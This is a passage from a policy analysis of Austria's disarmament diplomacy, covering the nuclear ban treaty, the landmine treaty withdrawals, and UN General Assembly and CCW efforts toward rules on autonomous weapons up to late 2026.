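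Such a change is most likely among allies, because the treaty forbids its parties to host nuclear weapons or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to use or possess them. Hill cites Norwegian legal scholars who concluded in 2018 that Norway could join and remain in NATO if it distanced itself from alliance documents endorsing nuclear use. They conceded that some allies would see this as a breach of solidarity, and Hill expects that any member that joined would face serious political consequences from NATO.

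For a time, a few European states moved slightly towards the treaty. Belgium's coalition government promised in 2020 to examine how the treaty could give "new impetus" to disarmament. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of the parties, but not to the third, in March 2025. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but never signed it, and joined NATO in 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of this, but a norm that holds only while allies feel safe is weaker than its supporters hope.

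ABP, the large Dutch public-sector pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. There is no sign that such divestments have slowed a weapons programme.

Campaigners could point instead to how seriously NATO takes the treaty. Hill calls it rare, and perhaps unprecedented, for the alliance's governing council to comment on a treaty that was not yet in force and that its members opposed. The council also denied that the treaty contributes to customary international law, which binds states through general practice rather than signature. A state that objects to a customary rule from the beginning can usually avoid being bound by it. Allies still rejected "any attempt to delegitimise nuclear deterrence" in NATO's *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026). Their continued objections suggest that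 they think the stigma could do harm.

The critics' claims are in some tension, since a treaty with no effect could not also endanger strategic stability. They can resolve this by arguing that the treaty affects only democracies, but their objection then becomes that it weakens the wrong side, rather than that it is futile.

The treaty also serves a purpose that does not depend on the nuclear powers, because it requires parties to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated land. The review conference agreed to set up an international mechanism for helping victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties adopted nine decisions and a political declaration by consensus. In the declaration they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines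 and policies", as reported in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Such language is easier to agree on when no party has nuclear weapons.

NATO's complaint about verification still has merit. The treaty relies on a "competent international authority" to confirm that a state has disarmed but does not name one, and Hill calls the arrangements "clearly underdeveloped". More than five years after the treaty took effect, the parties were still discussing which body and what technology to use, according to the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*. The gap has had no practical consequences so far because no party has had any weapons to dismantle.

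Norms can take decades to form, so the absence of results after six years does not refute the argument about stigma. The argument would be weaker if allies kept moving closer to nuclear deterrence while the treaty's membership grew, if nuclear-armed governments could expand their arsenals without political consequences, or if countries gave up a ban once they felt threatened. The landmine treaty is old enough to test the last of these conditions.

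### The landmine treaty under threat

The parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the treaty appears to have influenced some countries outside it. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 the Obama administration gave up their use everywhere except the Korean peninsula. The treaty cannot fully explain this restraint, because the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The change was not secure either. The Trump administration lifted the restrictions in 2020, President Biden restored them in 2022, and in November 2024 he approved a shipment of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has mined large areas of Ukraine since 2022.

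In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, and they argued that their armies needed every available means of stopping an invasion. A party can leave after six months' notice, and Poland, the last of the five to leave, did so in February 2026. A country at war cannot leave until the war ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

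Five states have left a treaty with more than 160 parties, but most of the others face no threat of invasion and give up little by staying, so their membership is weak evidence of what they would do in the same position. The main counterexample is Norway, which also borders Russia but has stayed. The departing governments also promised to follow the law of war and protect civilians, which suggests that they still felt they had to justify leaving. Even so, the withdrawals are the critics' best evidence, because these democracies had accepted the humanitarian argument and kept to the ban for years, then left when it seemed to put them at a disadvantage against a neighbour that had never joined.

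### Whether the model fits autonomous weapons

Inspectors can count and destroy mines and warheads, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, missile or gun turret through software. Ukraine, for example, uses drones that can keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the radio link. If the operator chose that target, the drone falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. A software update that let the drone choose its own targets would bring it within the definition, but an inspector examining it from outside would see no difference.

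Benjamin Tallis, who works for Helsing, a German company that makes military AI, doubts that autonomous weapons are fundamentally new. He gave his personal view at a May 2025 discussion that the Austrian government helped arrange, recorded in Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He argued that armies have always relied on delegating limited tasks. Commanders trust subordinates who have trained for a task and passed tests in it, and he saw no significant difference in trusting a machine on the same basis for many tasks. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range already delegates part of the work to a radar and a self-guiding missile.

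Tallis also thought that greater precision would spare civilians, given how inaccurate earlier bombing had been, and would help democracies avoid wars of attrition. He said that an arms race was bad, but that losing one to authoritarian governments would be worse.

His missile example leaves out the choice of target, the decision Austria cares about most, because the pilot has normally made it before firing. A precise weapon can still hit the wrong person if its software selected the wrong target. Unlike a machine, a subordinate who commits a crime can stand trial.

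Anja Kaspersen, a former director for disarmament affairs in Geneva, answered Tallis for the IEEE, the engineers' association. She disputed that testing justifies trust, because AI systems "adapt, drift and behave differently in different contexts". She said that no current system is built to do what a good subordinate does, which is to understand what the commander is trying to achieve and adjust when the situation changes. Armed forces also tend to buy AI ready-made, and the people who will use it often have little say in the specifications.

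Kaspersen's account poses a problem for both sides. If these systems behave differently as their surroundings change, a test before purchase cannot establish that they are safe, and it would also be hard to write a treaty that sorts them into permitted and prohibited models. She placed responsibility in people's decisions about design, purchase and use, and recommended an IEEE procurement standard that helps buyers question sellers' claims.

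Existing treaties offer precedents for Austria's proposed limits on time, area and targets. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons restricts where armed forces may use them but does not ban possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, since many also have peaceful uses. The landmine treaty distinguishes weapons by how they are triggered, banning mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact but allowing a similar charge that a soldier detonates by command. These precedents weaken the objection that autonomy is difficult to define.

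The objection about verification is harder to answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and the United States, Russia and China are all parties. Investigators might be able to tell from an autonomous weapon's records whether its user kept to the limits, but only if the user kept honest records and handed them over. Governments accept many rules of war without a way to verify compliance in advance. They may be less willing to accept such a rule for autonomous weapons if they believe that a machine waiting for human approval will lose to one that does not wait.

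The objection is strongest for a smaller country under attack. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and weapons that need fewer operators help make up the difference. The states bordering Russia have similar reasons to want such weapons. In the nuclear debate, Austria could speak for countries that had already given up nuclear weapons and lost nothing by banning them, but many of the countries it now hopes to persuade could build or buy autonomous weapons. Even under Austria's two-tier proposal, the restrictions on attacking people could affect weapons meant for use against advancing infantry.

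European governments have been reluctant to accept binding limits on military AI. Aloisia Wörgetter, Austria's ambassador to the Council of Europe, said in the same discussion that Austria had tried and failed to have defence included in the Council's 2024 convention on artificial intelligence. Many of the governments in those talks are Austria's partners in the European Union, so the resistance does not come only from the great powers.

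### Where the two sides disagree

- **The danger of going without the weapon.** Critics fear being attacked by a country that did not give it up. Austria and the campaigners think that the weapon's spread and eventual use are the greater danger. The evidence on harm presented at the conferences bears on only one half of this comparison.
- **How long a norm may take.** For supporters, a treaty without the military powers is an early stage in a change that may take a generation. Critics judge it by the weapons it removes, and so far the nuclear ban has removed none.
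- **Rules that nobody can check on the other side.** Austria would accept limits that depend largely on each army's own discipline. Governments that expect to fight Russia or China doubt that their enemy would observe them.
- **Who chooses the target.** Tallis regards this as one more task that a commander can delegate after enough testing. For Austria, a person has to make the choice, and a more accurate machine would not change that.

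## Whether General Assembly votes have moved the Geneva talks, 2022 to 2026

Austria has used the General Assembly more cautiously for autonomous weapons than it did for nuclear weapons in 2016. Its resolutions there since 2023 have so far left the drafting of rules to the CCW in Geneva. Governments disagree about whether this pressure from the General Assembly helps or harms the CCW, which decides by consensus.

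### The dispute over forums

Supporters value the Assembly partly because it gives a say to the more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW. They also think a large vote shows how much demand there is for new rules and how few governments oppose them. Human Rights Watch (2024), a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, adds that diplomats in New York can take up matters that the Geneva talks have neglected, such as human rights law and the spread of the weapons.

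Opponents want to keep the subject in Geneva, where the main military powers take part and can block any decision. They think a second forum would duplicate those talks and weaken them. In November 2025 Russia told the First Committee that few states had taken part in the Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons that May, and that the consultations had merely repeated familiar positions. Belarus wanted governments to use existing bodies, including the CCW's expert group. Both were explaining why they objected to a separate Dutch and South Korean draft on military AI, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). They object to Austria's initiative on similar grounds.

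If the opponents are right, the Geneva talks should have stalled or narrowed after the votes, whereas if the supporters are right, at least some of the governments that were blocking a treaty should have made concessions.

### The resolutions in New York

The Assembly's involvement began in 2022, when 70 states made a joint statement in the First Committee. On 1 November 2023 the committee adopted the first resolution on autonomous weapons, which put the subject on the next year's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views. The 2024 resolution added two days of consultations in New York, open to all UN members, the Red Cross, campaigners and industry. The consultations took place in May 2025, and 96 states attended.

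The 2025 resolution "encourages" states to hold more exchanges, without saying where or when, and provides for no further meeting. Its main new element concerns the Geneva talks. The draft published by the United Nations calls on CCW members to work towards completing their text "with a view to future negotiations".

| Resolution | What was new | Sponsors, including Austria | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Full Assembly (yes–no–abstain) |
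|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Report by the Secretary-General | 43 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | Two days of consultations in New York | 27 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | Call to complete the Geneva text | 31 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In October 2026 the First Committee backed another draft, with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

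The number of yes votes is a poor guide to whether support is growing, because it depends heavily on which delegations vote. In 2023 the total fell from 164 in the committee to 152 in the full Assembly seven weeks later, mainly because ten fewer delegations voted. In 2024 it rose from 161 to 166 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Human Rights Watch called 166 a record, but the number of states that voted no or abstained was also at its highest that day, at 18. In each of the six votes from 2023 to 2025, 90 to 93 per cent of those voting were in favour.

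The names of the other states are more informative. In the full Assembly they were:

- 2023: Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no. China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Niger had voted no in committee.
- 2024: Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and Ukraine abstained.
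- 2025: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained.

Russia has opposed every resolution and China has abstained each time. India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in committee in 2025. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third.

When the First Committee voted on individual paragraphs in 2025, India abstained on the one that mentions future negotiations, then voted for the resolution as a whole. Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania did the same. The UN record shows 135 votes for that paragraph, 5 against and 13 abstentions, compared with 156 votes for the whole text. Absences explain some of the gap, but 135 is still the better measure of support for negotiations.

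The votes on individual paragraphs also help explain the American position. The United States voted for the paragraph that encouraged further exchanges. It opposed the one on future negotiations, another that noted the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, and the decision to keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda. It was the only country to vote against the paragraph that welcomed the New York consultations. The United States was therefore willing to continue talking, but did not want the Assembly to keep returning to the subject or to steer the talks towards a treaty.

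Austria's draft probably did not cause the United States to change course. On the same day in December 2025, the United States voted against several other disarmament texts, including two on outer space, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). In October 2026, it cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which the First Committee had adopted without a vote in each of the previous four years, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026).

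### Mexico and the other sponsors

Austria has led the resolutions but has not written them alone. The first text came out of consultations in Geneva and New York among states from several regions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Twenty states, including Mexico, Costa Rica, Ireland, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Switzerland, sponsored all three resolutions. In 2025, 21 states including Mexico tabled the draft, and ten more joined later.

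UN drafts do not record which sponsor wrote which clause, so it is hard to tell how much of the wording came from Mexico. Its political contribution is clearer. Mexico had already helped lead the nuclear initiative, and with Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines among the sponsors, opponents cannot easily dismiss the autonomous weapons initiative as European.

The group of sponsors has become less European. Fifteen NATO members sponsored the 2023 resolution, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Three did so in 2024 (Belgium, Croatia and Norway), and only Belgium did in 2025. Most of the others still voted in favour. The Netherlands may have held back because its ambassador was chairing the expert group in Geneva, but that would not explain why the others did. Voting for a text that would pass anyway has few consequences for a government, but sponsoring it means helping to defend it,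 and NATO governments have become less willing to do that.

Campaigners complain that none of the three resolutions opens negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called that year's result "extremely disappointing" for that reason. Its *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames "a small number of highly-militarised states" for cutting back the 2024 text, and Human Rights Watch singles out the United States. The sponsors could have kept a stronger draft and won the vote, as the nuclear ban's supporters did in 2016, but they wrote the resolution to support the expert group's mandate. Concern for the Geneva talks thus limited what the Assembly did.

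### The talks in Geneva

On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after the First Committee's first vote on autonomous weapons, CCW members gave their expert group a new mandate. The group was to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (Human Rights Watch 2024). This let the group draft provisions without deciding whether they would form a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

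From 2024 the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised after each round of comments. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 46 such countries by the end of that year. In March 2026 another 26 joined them, and the African members of the CCW spoke as a group in favour of a binding instrument. Four more countries joined in the last session, bringing the total to 76. Seventy of them belong to the CCW, which is more than half its membership.

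That session ran into the weekend, and on 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus. The figure probably counts all members, since only 53 states had spoken by the final morning. The agreed text includes a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

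The 76 states had endorsed versions from before the final week, so their support does not necessarily cover the text that everyone accepted. Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiating on.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what should happen to the text. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the whole week in informal meetings without adopting an agenda. This account comes from Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who spoke to Deen (2026) for *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

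The states behind Brazil's statement wanted negotiations on the existing text. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

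After talks that ran through the last night, the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf said they had avoided the word "negotiate", and that Russia had insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

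Deen's headline overstates the case in calling this a dead end. Since 2023 the expert group had been working on elements of an instrument, and it must now produce the instrument itself, in two years rather than the five Washington wanted. But the members could satisfy this mandate with voluntary guidelines, and any one of them can still block an agreement. They also did not go as far as the Assembly's 2025 resolution, which at least mentioned future negotiations.

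### How much the votes explain

The best evidence that the resolutions helped comes from 2023. India and Russia voted against the resolution on 1 November, but about two weeks later neither blocked a CCW mandate to draft elements of an instrument. They may have made this concession in the CCW, where they had a veto, to keep the subject from moving to a forum where they had none. Other explanations are possible. The CCW had to decide on the group's future work that month anyway, and in October the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had jointly called for a treaty by 2026.

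The chair's drafting explains the growth from 42 supporters to 76 better than the votes do. Most governments had already voted for resolutions in 2023 and 2024, but those votes did not commit them to any particular rules. The rolling text gave them something specific to endorse. The timing also counts against the resolutions as the main cause, because Brazil delivered its first joint statement in Geneva two months before the First Committee in New York called for the text's completion.

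The two efforts overlap, since many of the same countries are behind both. Lex International, a Geneva funder of policy work, told The Express Tribune that Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the push for negotiations. All three had sponsored at least one of the Assembly's resolutions. Preparing those resolutions every autumn probably helped keep the group together, although that is difficult to prove.

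Deen links the demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons to drone attacks in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though people still choose the targets for many of these drones. The same wars have also made governments that feel threatened more reluctant to accept limits. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted yes in committee a year later, when the text provided for no new meetings in New York.

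There is little sign that the votes damaged the Geneva talks. The expert group agreed on a text after three Assembly resolutions, and Russia, which has complained about duplication, obstructed the Review Conference over a different matter. The resolutions kept the subject on the agenda and may have helped secure the 2023 mandate, but they did not overcome resistance to a treaty. In September 2026, Lex International still listed the United States, Russia, Israel and India among the main opponents of negotiations, although India had voted yes in the Assembly the year before.

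### Austria's position since

Austria has continued to work in both the General Assembly and the Geneva talks. Only Russia spoke more often than Austria at the expert group's March 2026 session, according to Automated Decision Research. In late September, Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger backed the Secretary-General's call for an international instrument, as reported in Al Bayan's *النمسا تدعو إلى صياغة قواعد دولية تنظم استخدام الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026). Austria repeated its demand for clear rules the day after the Review Conference ended, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026).

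On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of the Austrian parliament's lower house voted unanimously for a ban on autonomous weapon systems, to strengthen the foreign ministry's position. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026) uses the word "Verbot" (ban) without qualification, which goes further than the ministry's two-tier proposal. Such resolutions express parliament's wishes but do not legally bind the government. The vote still shows that every party in parliament supports Austria's policy, so a change of government is unlikely to end it.

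Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to pursue them outside the CCW if it remains blocked. He thought their decision would depend on what the expert group produces in 2027 and 2028. By early December 2026, Austria had not announced a treaty process of its own. If it started one now, the military powers could argue that it had abandoned the Geneva talks just after their members agreed to draft an instrument.
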